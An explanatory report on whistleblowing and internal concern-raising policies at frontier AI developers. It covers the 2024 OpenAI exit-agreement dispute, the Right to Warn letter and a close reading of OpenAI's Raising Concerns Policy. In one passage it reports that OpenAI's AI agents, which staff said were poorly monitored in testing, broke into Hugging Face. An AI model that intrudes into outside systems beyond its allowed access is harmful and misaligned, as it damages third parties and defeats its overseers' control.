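# Internal concern-raising and anonymous reporting policies at frontier AI developers

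## How internal reporting channels work and why AI developers have them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several have written concern-raising policies, which set out what staff may report, to whom, how the company will handle the report and how it will protect the person who made it. Campaigners and lawmakers usually call these whistleblowing policies. An internal channel is any route for reporting inside the company, such as a manager, a compliance team or a hotline that an outside firm runs for the company. A report to anyone outside the company, such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist, is an external disclosure.

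These channels matter because staff see things that outsiders cannot. They read test results before a model comes out and know about incidents that never reach the press, and some sit in the meetings where executives decide to launch. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute argues that only insiders can identify some of the risks, because the technology is complex and the commercial pressure is strong. As an outsider, the institute worked mainly from public material and could not verify what companies told it. It did not grade how much companies invest in protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because companies rarely disclose it.

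### The path of a report

Suppose an engineer learns that the company ran its biological-weapons tests on an early version of a model, trained the model further, and now plans to release the later version based on the old results. The engineer believes this breaks a published promise. ISO's *Whistleblowing management systems* (ISO 37002, 2021), the international standard, divides the handling of a report into four stages: receiving it, assessing it, addressing it and concluding the case. In practice these stages involve about eight steps, and the report can fail at any of them.

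The engineer first has to choose whom to tell. Most people go to their line manager, which is natural but sometimes a mistake. *Internal whistleblowing systems* (Terracol, 2022), a set of principles for the anti-corruption group Transparency International, recommends that companies train managers to recognise a report, and warn staff that a manager may be less impartial than a dedicated officer and may not protect their identity as well. In this case, the manager may be the person who chose to rely on the old results, or may mistake the complaint for grumbling and tell nobody.

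The engineer also decides at intake how much to reveal. In a confidential report, the recipient knows the reporter's name and promises to share it only with a limited group. In an anonymous report, the recipient never learns the name. Terracol warns that colleagues may trace either kind back to the reporter if the organisation is small or the reporter has already talked about the problem at work. A handler who doesn't know who made an anonymous report will also find it harder to keep that person's identity hidden. Anonymity makes follow-up questions difficult too, unless the channel lets the handler write back. The hotline company Navex, whose figures Terracol cites, found a substantiation rate of 39 per cent for anonymous reports and 50 per cent for named ones.

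ISO asks for a reasonable belief, not proof, from the engineer. A belief is reasonable if another person in the same circumstances would share it. Company policies often use the term "good faith", which under Terracol's principles should not be a test of character, though it can sound like one. An engineer who dislikes the head of the launch team and is honestly worried about the tests deserves the same protection as anyone else. Someone who knowingly reports a falsehood does not deserve that protection.

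Next, the company acknowledges that it has received the report. Without an acknowledgement, the engineer cannot tell whether anyone has read it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblowing Directive, requires one within seven days, and the International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, recommends the same limit in its guidelines (ICC (2022)). But that limit suits a report about accounting fraud better than one about a model launch. If the release is five days away, the company can meet the deadline and still reply after the model is public. ICC cautions that these systems are generally unsuitable for emergencies.

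Someone then has to triage the report, which means judging how likely and how severe the harm is and whether the concern falls within the policy's scope, the kinds of concern the company accepts and acts on. Definitions of scope differ a good deal. ISO's covers any act or omission that can cause harm, including a risk to public safety. The European Union protects reports about breaches of EU law in listed areas, including product safety and network security, and about acts that defeat the purpose of those laws.

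The engineer's report can fail at triage even if nobody behaves badly. ICC tells companies to separate reports from information about issues that managers should fix in the normal course of business, and stale test results can look like either. If the person doing triage files the matter as a technical disagreement, it goes back to the team that made the decision. As a partial safeguard, Terracol recommends that nobody move a report to another complaints system without the reporter's consent, and that a report of mixed or unclear scope stay in the channel the reporter chose.

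A company has to decide who can investigate a report impartially. Terracol wants a whistleblowing officer who reports directly to both the board and the chief executive, with a separate procedure for complaints about that officer. At an AI developer, the only people who understand biological-risk tests well enough to judge a shortcut may be the people who ran them. The Future of Life Institute looks for investigators who are independent of the department under suspicion and technically competent in AI safety, but a small company may employ nobody who is both.

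During fact-finding, the investigator reads logs, interviews staff and hears from the accused, who has a right to respond and to be presumed innocent. Every question can help reveal who made the report. If only four people knew which version of the model the testers used, asking about it narrows the possible reporters to those four.

After the investigation, the company decides how to respond. If the investigator confirms the report, Terracol expects the company to stop the wrongdoing, discipline those responsible, repair the damage and, where appropriate, tell the authorities. She also expects it to fix a weak procedure even if nobody broke a rule. In the engineer's case, that would mean rerunning the tests before release. But ICC advises that managers and human resources take part in decisions on discipline and remedies, so an investigator who is right about the tests may lack the power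 to delay the release.

Feedback should reach the engineer within three months. The European Union defines feedback as information on the action the company has taken or plans to take, and the reasons for it. Sources disagree on how much detail to give. ICC normally advises against sharing findings with the reporter. Terracol wants the reporter to receive a conclusion on each allegation and to comment before the investigator finalises the result. Her approach seems better for safety concerns. An engineer who hears only that the company has dealt with the matter cannot judge whether to report the concern outside the company. The engineer may also be the only person able to spot that the new tests repeat the old mistake.

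Companies most easily forget the last step, monitoring for retaliation, because the case looks finished by then. Retaliation is harm done to someone at work because they raised a concern. The European Union's examples include dismissal, withheld training, a poor performance review, ostracism and psychiatric referral, and ISO also includes a failure to take reasonable care to prevent harm. A manager may give a bad review ten months after the report and cite some other reason for it. The Future of Life Institute therefore looks for at least twelve months of active monitoring after an investigation closes. European law also makes retaliation easier to prove. Once a person shows that they made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes retaliation, and whoever took the action against them has to justify it.

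### Safety frameworks and the broken promise

An investigator in a bribery case can measure the conduct against a law, but the engineer's complaint rests on something newer, the company's safety framework. In this document, a developer publishes its commitments on testing for severe risks and guarding against them. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A typical framework names the dangers the company will look for, such as help with biological weapons, sets a capability threshold for each, and lists the safeguards the company will put in place once a model reaches that threshold.

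General employment law tends to protect reports of illegality, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise, such as a promise to run a test, does not necessarily break the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025), a submission to a California working group on frontier AI, describes the state's main provision, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report violations of a law or regulation to a government agency or inside the company. California's SB 53 and similar statutes have since made some of these promises legal duties, but employees who report breaches of the rest depend on what their employer's own policy covers. The Future of Life Institute therefore checks whether each policy explicitly protects reports that the company has broken its own framework. It also checks for protection of people who report the deception of outside evaluators or the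 suppression of safety results.

A second difficulty is that the company can change its own promises. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun eroding before governments have built a durable alternative. If a company deletes its requirement to test the final version of a model the day before a launch, an engineer who files an internal noncompliance report about that launch has no breach to point to, even though the model is just as dangerous as it was before the change.

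### The standards behind the policies

ISO 37002, the ICC guidelines, Transparency International's principles and the Whistleblowing Directive are the usual benchmarks for a company's internal reporting channel. Only the directive has legal force, through national laws that require private employers with 50 or more workers to set up internal channels. The four agree on a good deal, but this is less impressive than it looks because they draw on one another. The ICC aligned its 2022 edition with the ISO standard and the directive, and Terracol wrote Transparency International's principles to comply with both while going beyond them in places.

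These texts all call for an impartial recipient, timely handling, and protection against retaliation, which includes keeping the reporter's name secret. They also share a looser commitment to measurement. ISO devotes a clause to indicators, internal audit and management review, and ICC encourages periodic audits. Appeal has the weakest support of the shared elements. The three texts that set deadlines differ as follows.

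| | ICC | Terracol | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | Typically within seven days | A strict, short deadline | Within seven days |
| Feedback | Typically within three months | Within three months, then at least every three months | Within three months of acknowledgement |
| Anonymous reports | Each company decides | Companies should accept them | Each member state decides |
| Appeal against the handling of a report | None | For the reporter and the accused | None inside the company |
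| Public figures on use | Encouraged | Every year | No duty on companies |

The Future of Life Institute scores AI companies' policies on 29 items, which it based on ISO, ICC and the directive, adding some that are specific to AI. It asks for a formal appeal to an independent body and for regular figures on outcomes, timeliness and retaliation, so a company could follow the ICC guidelines in full and still lose marks.

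### Whose interests a channel serves

Internal reporting appeals to companies because it lets them correct problems early. Terracol gives the example of Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion on its balance sheet could not be found. The case shows how damaging a late discovery can be, but not that a better hotline would have led to an earlier one. An AI developer that hears about outdated tests before a launch can repeat them. After the launch, it has to recall a model that people are already using, and if it has published the weights, it cannot recall them.

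Someone who reports a concern wants to keep their job and their career. Few companies build frontier models, so a bad reputation at one could shut them out of much of the field. The European Union counts industry-wide blacklisting as retaliation.

The public has an interest in knowing about dangers that the company may not share. *Call on AI companies*, a campaign post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that everyone loses when internal systems fail, because the company misses its chance to fix the problem, employees run needless risks, and the public stays unaware of a danger until it may have become a crisis. A working channel can also leave the public unaware if, after an engineer reports a concern, the company reruns the tests, finds a danger, fixes it and tells nobody. ICC, which represents business, holds that staff should always be advised to report internally first. The European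 Union lets them go straight to the authorities, and asks governments to encourage internal reporting only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation.

Some secrecy is still legitimate. A report about biological-weapons tests may contain the dangerous answers themselves, and a report about poor security could help a thief steal the model weights. An internal channel lets an engineer hand over the full evidence without disclosing it outside the company, as a call to a newspaper would. For that reason, Terracol insists that companies should not refuse reports because they contain trade secrets, and suggests special channels, with suitably cleared staff, for classified material. The European Union goes further and frees whistleblowers from liability for revealing trade secrets if they reasonably believed they had to do so to expose a breach.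 The need to protect a report's contents does not justify keeping the rules for handling reports secret. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, argues that a whistleblowing policy contains no trade secrets that could give a company a competitive advantage.

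## The 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

The demand for better concern-raising policies at AI companies grew out of a dispute over what departing OpenAI employees had to sign. On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that the exit agreement barred former employees from revealing company information (nondisclosure) and, for life, from criticising the company (non-disparagement). Vox added, in a passage quoted on software developer Willison's blog (2024), that former employees would break the agreement just by admitting it existed.

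People signed to keep their equity, the ownership shares that made up much of their pay. Shares vest on a schedule, and staff at technology companies tend to assume they will keep any that have vested. At OpenAI, anyone who refused to sign the exit agreement, or signed and later broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was often worth millions of dollars.

### The exit agreements and OpenAI's reversal

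Five days later Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. OpenAI's separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested shares. In two cases the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One employee asked for another week and was told that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".

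After one former employee refused the first agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. It told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company lets staff sell their shares. Because OpenAI had no publicly traded stock, an employee excluded from those sales might own shares worth millions of dollars on paper and be unable to turn them into cash. OpenAI could exclude people this way and still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's shares.

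OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised on 18 May. He said the company had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and wrote of the provision, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox found Kwon's signature on a separation letter that spelled out the threat. It also found Altman's signature on April 2023 documents for the holding company that managed staff equity, which gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel shares or block their sale. Altman may not have read the clauses, but his signature makes his claim that he didn't know harder to believe.

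On 23 May OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. CNBC (2024), which saw the memo, reported that the company would also remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former employees from existing ones, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering a majority of past employees. OpenAI had not yet promised equal access to tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price as everyone else and that the company did not expect this to change.

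### The Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, had left that spring without signing the exit agreement. Quartz reported that he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company openly, although OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares. On 4 June, he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

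The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid "disparagement" or criticism over risk-related concerns. Nor will it retaliate for such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit".
2. The company will provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which staff, past and present, can take risk-related concerns to its board, to regulators, and to "an appropriate independent organization with relevant expertise".
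3. The company will support "a culture of open criticism". Current and former staff may raise risk-related concerns about its technologies with the public, the board, regulators or a suitable independent organisation, provided they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. The company will not retaliate against present or past employees for publicly sharing confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". Staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily. Once an adequate anonymous process exists, they should try it first, but until then they keep their freedom to go to the public.

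The Right to Warn letter calls for a "verifiably anonymous" process, which suggests that employees should be able to check for themselves that the system cannot expose them. This goes well beyond an ordinary hotline, where many companies promise that nobody will try to identify a caller, but employees have to trust that promise. The letter contains no technical design for such a process, and it would be hard to build one for someone who works on a company laptop.

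The Right to Warn letter called for a single process through which employees could raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and an independent expert body, but it did not name a body for the last role. A board can overrule the chief executive, but its members may know little about AI testing and may have close ties to management. A regulator has legal powers, though in 2024 the United States had no agency with general authority over frontier AI. An independent body of experts could judge the technical evidence without answering to the company, but it could not order the company to stop a launch.

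In 2024, AI companies had only weak duties to share what they knew about their systems' risks with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signatories justified their principles by arguing that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. Yet confidentiality agreements, they argued, let employees complain only to the company that may be at fault.

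The letter's signatories argued that whistleblower law does not fill this gap, because ordinary protections "focus on illegal activity" and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 illustrates the problem. The Washington Post's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that the company squeezed its safety testing into one week to meet the release date, despite employees' concerns and a safety pledge it had made to the White House in July 2023. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Even if the employees were right, the White House pledge was voluntary, so anyone who reported the rushed tests could not count on a law that protects reports of lawbreaking.

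The argument holds up well, but it leaves open how broad the new protection should be. The letter does not define "risk-related". A report that the company skipped a biological-weapons test clearly qualifies. On a natural reading, so does the opinion that nobody should build more capable models. A company can easily promise not to punish an employee for that opinion, but it is much harder to say what an investigator should do with it or how much confidential material the employee may reveal to support it.

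### Replies to the letter

OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record of providing capable and safe systems. It later said that in April 2024, before the letter appeared, it had introduced an Integrity Line that employees could use anonymously at any hour. This met part of the demand for anonymous reporting, but an internal hotline doesn't give staff an anonymous route to a regulator or an independent body.

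Some readers thought the signatories had little to disclose. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying press coverage concerned a version of GPT-4 in Microsoft's Bing search engine. Some employees believed that Microsoft had released it without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. The newsletter also suggests that the signatories' agreements may have forbidden them to say more. That is plausible, but outsiders cannot test it, because they cannot tell whether a quiet employee has nothing to reveal or is barred from speaking.

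Companies' main objection to legal protection for whistleblowers has been the risk to trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against bills with such protections for this reason, according to The Information. The worry is reasonable for some disclosures, since an employee who posts details of a training method to prove that a model is dangerous also reveals them to competitors. But it is a poor reason to oppose protecting confidential reports to a regulator, who can keep the details secret. The letter's signatories had already excluded trade secrets from the open criticism they wanted companies to allow. The objection is strongest against their request to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort, where they asked only that staff reveal no more than necessary.

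Others hold that public criticism should wait until internal routes have failed. Business groups such as the ICC advise staff to report internally first, and the signatories accepted much of this view. They agreed to use an adequate process before going public, if one existed and reached people outside the company. The two sides disagree about who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed, and the letter includes no test or deadline for deciding this.

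*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives about events at OpenAI that year. They wrote that two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Months later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company could say the internal route had worked because the employees received an answer, but the employees could equally say it had failed when executives put the schedule first.

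### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

While the signatories asked for new promises, one or more other OpenAI insiders turned to existing law. In June 2024 they anonymously filed a whistleblower complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, and on 1 July they sent a letter to its chair, Gary Gensler. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that they wanted the SEC to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from speaking to regulators.

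SEC Rule 21F-17(a) prohibits impeding anyone from telling SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements broke this rule. They said the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also said the agreements required employees to keep the terms secret and to waive the payments that Congress had created to reward whistleblowers. The whistleblowers argued that OpenAI's reforms in May did not settle the matter. In 2015 the SEC had penalised the engineering company KBR over a similar clause even though KBR agreed to rewrite it.

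In July five U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI would stop enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements and drop other terms that could punish public critics, such as limits on selling equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that Kwon replied with a pledge not to enforce the agreements unless they were mutual. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, asked for the revised agreements. Grassley (2024) also asked how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities since 2023, whether OpenAI had agreed each time, and how many SEC investigations it had faced. His staff had requested documents twice in July and had received none by the time he wrote. OpenAI's spokesperson said that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, but outsiders could not check this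 because the company had not yet published the policy.

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but The Washington Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation. No penalty, settlement or finding against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public since. The SEC usually investigates in private, so it could have found nothing, dropped the matter or never started investigating. The SEC still enforces the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a fine for the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing.

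Even if the whistleblowers had won, most of the open letter's demands would have remained unmet. The SEC's rule protects people who report possible violations of securities law to the SEC. It offers little to an employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to release but knows of no lie to investors.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

The dispute also reached Anthropic, founded by several former OpenAI employees. In July 2024 one of its co-founders said publicly that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. The co-founder said Anthropic had concluded that the practice conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. It would not enforce existing terms against anyone who raised a safety concern, and people who had signed them were free to disclose that they had.

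The co-founder stressed that Anthropic had never tied these terms to vested equity. This difference is important because departing OpenAI employees stood to lose equity they had already earned. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who turns it down loses a few weeks' or months' pay that they had not yet earned.

Anthropic was less candid about secrecy. The co-founder said that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" on whether people could disclose that they had signed. A former employee replied that his own agreement had explicitly forbidden him to mention it. Anthropic then said it did not deny having offered confidential agreements, and it released him from his agreement completely. Like OpenAI, it still intended to honour mutual agreements.

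### What companies have since put in writing

In September 2024 William Saunders, one of the signatories, included the letter's four principles in his written testimony to the Senate (Saunders, 2024). OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) the following month. The policy banned retaliation and confirmed that staff could report to government agencies, but its AI safety category covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies, which left out the unregulated risks that were the open letter's main concern. OpenAI expanded the policy in January 2026, and the new version handles AI Safety Concerns separately from misconduct. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

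The promise not to silence critics has come closer to adoption than the other three principles. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to it in writing, with exceptions for mutual agreements. Anthropic's promise not to enforce old terms covers only safety concerns. Meta, by contrast, has enforced an exit agreement against a former employee.

Companies have only partly adopted the Right to Warn letter's principle on anonymous reporting. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept anonymous reports, and reports that Anthropic has broken its own safety framework can reach its board. Neither company appears to offer a process that lets staff verify their anonymity, or one that also sends reports to regulators and an independent expert body. Other companies may have promised more in private policies. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), which sets out companies' survey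 answers, OpenAI linked to a public policy, while two other companies said they had one but kept it private.

OpenAI has also only partly met the Right to Warn letter's principle of open criticism. Its current policy describes open communication and constructive debate as essential to its culture, and the company recognises a right to go to government agencies, but this is narrower than letting staff raise concerns with the public or with independent experts.

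No company appears to have promised to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Constantin reports that the company had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. If that is true and the chats were about risk, the letter's principle of open criticism would have covered them. If OpenAI is right, even the letter's last-resort protection might not have covered them, because it applies to people who go public after other processes have failed,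 and these messages were private.

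## OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

OpenAI was the first frontier developer to publish its concern-raising policy. The October 2024 version was three pages long. On 12 January 2026, the company replaced it with a thirteen-page version, of which nine pages apply to everyone and four add terms for particular countries. OpenAI (2026) describes the policy as protecting employees' right to make "protected disclosures", which are reports that employees cannot legally be punished for making.

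OpenAI's website still carried the January text in July 2026, and the company appears to have published no revision since. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a new process for reporting safety issues internally. The framework behind it, set out in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses cases of models behaving in unexpected or worrying ways. This framework is separate from the Raising Concerns Policy, which still governs how staff raise concerns and what protection they get.

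### The 2024 text

Under the 2024 policy, allegations of misconduct went to investigators, and certain kinds went straight to the Audit Committee of OpenAI's board. Complaints about a business or policy decision went to the teams responsible for that subject. OpenAI put "research and product roadmap or launches" in this second group. The engineer's report about outdated biological-weapons tests could therefore have gone either to an investigator or to the people in charge of the launch, depending on how its first reader interpreted it.

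The earlier policy promised little to people who raised concerns. It set no deadlines, and those who gave their names might get feedback "on a case-by-case basis". OpenAI also asked staff not to conduct their own investigations, because these might compromise the company's. That makes sense in a fraud case, where an amateur can alert the culprit, but it is odd advice for safety researchers, whose ordinary work is to investigate what the models do. The 2026 text omits this request.

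The revision also dropped a sentence that was more useful to staff. The 2024 policy prohibited OpenAI personnel from trying to identify anyone who reported anonymously through the Integrity Line. In the 2026 text, OpenAI instead promises to respect requests for anonymity and states that it cannot access a report's metadata. But a colleague can still guess who wrote a report from its contents, and the old ban covered that kind of guessing.

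Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised the 2024 policy for its lack of detail on protections. Most OpenAI staff work "at will", so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and those who lose their jobs could also lose large future payouts. The article also objected that reports went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a report led to a dispute. This slightly overstates the legal team's role, since staff could also report to a manager or to human resources (HR), but the team did take reports and answered all questions about the policy.

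### Who has protection, and for what

The 2026 policy covers employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. Outside the European Union, it does not mention former employees. This is surprising because the earlier dispute was about people who had left, and OpenAI still expects them to keep its trade secrets. Former employees have whatever protection the law gives them, but OpenAI's own promise does not extend to them.

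OpenAI's policy protects contractors, but it asks them to report a misconduct concern to their own employer first if the concern does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. The employer then informs OpenAI "as appropriate". On a plain reading, a contractor who finds that their employer has invented some of the safety data it sells to OpenAI should first report the problem to that employer.

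OpenAI protects people who raise concerns in good faith, which it defines as a reasonable belief that misconduct may have occurred or that an AI Safety Concern needs more attention. Reports that someone knows to be false or misleading count as bad faith and are not protected. Sincere reports based on beliefs that others find unreasonable fall between these definitions. This will seldom matter in harassment cases, but it matters more in AI safety, where competent people disagree about which risks are real. The policy does not specify who decides whether a belief is reasonable. The 2024 text included protection "even if the concern later turns out to be unsubstantiated". The current policy omits that sentence, although a reasonable belief can still turn out to be wrong.

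OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers acts from dismissal and demotion to deliberately isolating someone. The policy now also protects staff who refuse to take part in misconduct or who help a colleague raise a concern. The 2024 text mentioned neither. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management". Some such exclusion is necessary, because otherwise filing a report would shield an employee from all criticism. But a manager who wants revenge could easily describe it as feedback or performance management, and the policy does not require the manager to prove that a bad review was honest, whereas European law effectively does.

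### How OpenAI handles misconduct reports

The 2026 policy has one procedure for misconduct and another for AI Safety Concerns. OpenAI defines misconduct as conduct that breaks a law, a regulation or company policy, or that endangers health and safety at work. An AI Safety Concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society.

| | Misconduct | AI Safety Concerns |
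|---|---|---|
| Who can receive a report | A manager, Compliance, HR or Employee Relations, Legal, Global Security Investigations, the Integrity Line and, in some countries, a grievance committee | Colleagues and managers in normal discussion, Compliance, the Integrity Line |
| Acknowledgement | Within 2 business days | No deadline |
| Formal investigation | Yes, if the allegation is credible | No |
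| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, and notice when the case closes | Notice when the review ends |
| Check for retaliation | 30 to 45 days after closure, for some types of report | None |
| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

After acknowledging a misconduct report, OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, typically Compliance, Employee Relations, Security Legal or Security. OpenAI may not be able to investigate a report that is too vague. If the report is specific enough, an investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or a policy.

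The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, and takes them to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". This is the weakest step, because OpenAI checks for conflicts when it assigns the case, and the policy includes no second check on the manager who helps settle the outcome. It also has no separate route for complaints about senior executives, to whom most managers ultimately answer.

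The deadlines are much shorter than the European Union's seven days and three months, which suits a company that may be about to launch a model. But OpenAI only "aims" to acknowledge a report in two days, and it can miss the 30-day update in "extenuating circumstances". The update need not contain a result, and the policy sets no deadline for finishing an investigation.

OpenAI's check for retaliation is limited. OpenAI says it "may" contact the reporter after certain types of report, and it names retaliation, discrimination, harassment and a hostile workplace. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention reports of falsified safety records. Any contact comes about a month after the case closes, so the check would miss a manager who waits until the next annual review to retaliate. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least a year of monitoring.

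### How OpenAI reviews an AI Safety Concern

The policy's examples of AI Safety Concerns include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, gaps in launch processes, weak safeguards against known risks, and new dangers from a model's growing capabilities. OpenAI prefers that staff raise these concerns first in ordinary research and launch discussions, because judging them is "a high context endeavor". Colleagues who know a test can often see in minutes whether a flaw matters, while a compliance officer might need a week. But those colleagues may also have a launch date to meet, so staff can go to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time.

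Compliance reviews the concern with subject-matter experts. It can conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision that the appropriate people have made or are making. It can also pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel that advises on severe risks), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance chooses among these options, and the policy gives the employee no right to insist that the concern go to the board.

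The review is meant to determine whether "the right decision makers" have decided, or are deciding, with enough information. OpenAI states that the review is not a formal investigation. In the engineer's case, Compliance would ask whether the people who approved the launch knew that the biological-weapons results came from an earlier version of the model. If they did not know, the review would bring that fact to someone who could delay the release. If they knew and went ahead, Compliance could close the matter without asking whether they were right, and if the decision broke no rule, the engineer would have no other procedure to use.

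The engineer's complaint is also hard to classify. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own safety framework, which makes it a noncompliance report, and OpenAI lists those reports among AI Safety Concerns. But the policy also has a misconduct category for AI safety violations. In 2024 this category included any violation of laws, regulations or company policies on safe development. The 2026 version still includes violations of laws and regulations, but only "intentional" violations of OpenAI's own policies. The engineer can therefore ask for a formal investigation with deadlines if the team skipped the new tests on purpose. If the team forgot, the report probably goes to the safety review, which has no formal investigation or deadlines.

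The general definition of misconduct can fairly be read to include any breach of company policy, and OpenAI invites staff to report when they are unsure. But someone outside the launch team often cannot tell whether a colleague skipped a step deliberately, which is for an investigation to determine. The policy has no rule for reports that fit both procedures. Terracol would leave such a report in the channel its author chose.

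### Reports to outside authorities

In 2024 OpenAI wrote only that it did not prohibit staff from going to government agencies. It now tells them, in more encouraging terms, that they are "always free" to report to an outside authority, need not notify OpenAI in advance, and are protected from retaliation if they act in good faith. This directly addresses the allegation about company consent in the whistleblowers' 2024 complaint to the SEC.

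The list of authorities has also grown to include Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, which staff can use to report breaches of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, or "potentially catastrophic safety issues". The second category is valuable because it covers safety issues even when no one has broken a law.

All of these recipients are public bodies, and OpenAI makes no similar promise for conversations with journalists, academics or outside safety organisations. On the web page that accompanies the policy, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. It still bans current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except where the law protects a disclosure, and cites the technology's importance for American national security. That is a good reason to keep model weights and training methods secret, but it does not help an employee who would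 have to describe something confidential to ask an independent expert whether a test result is alarming.

### What staff in the European Union get

The EU appendix applies in member states with 50 or more employees, and it grants several things that the main text does not promise to anyone else:

- Where EU law requires it, protection extends to former employees, job applicants, suppliers, shareholders and people who help a reporter.
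- OpenAI will not reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it. The same rule covers details that could point to the person.
- A reporter can ask to meet Compliance and will get the meeting within a reasonable time.
- Good-faith reports about possible breaches of EU law have protection even when it is uncertain how the law applies.

OpenAI promises US employees less confidentiality than the European rule provides. It shares the information in a report, including names, with a limited number of people who need to know, and it does not promise to ask the reporter first. American law does not prevent OpenAI from applying the European rule to everyone, and doing so would take little extra work because the company has already written the procedure.

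The appendix also explains when EU law may protect someone who goes to the press or a civil society group. Protection may apply if the person has already reported the problem and seen no appropriate action in time, if they reasonably believe that the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or if reporting to the authorities would risk retaliation or the destruction of evidence. These conditions are close to the last-resort principle in the Right to Warn letter, but OpenAI is describing the law and makes no commitment of its own.

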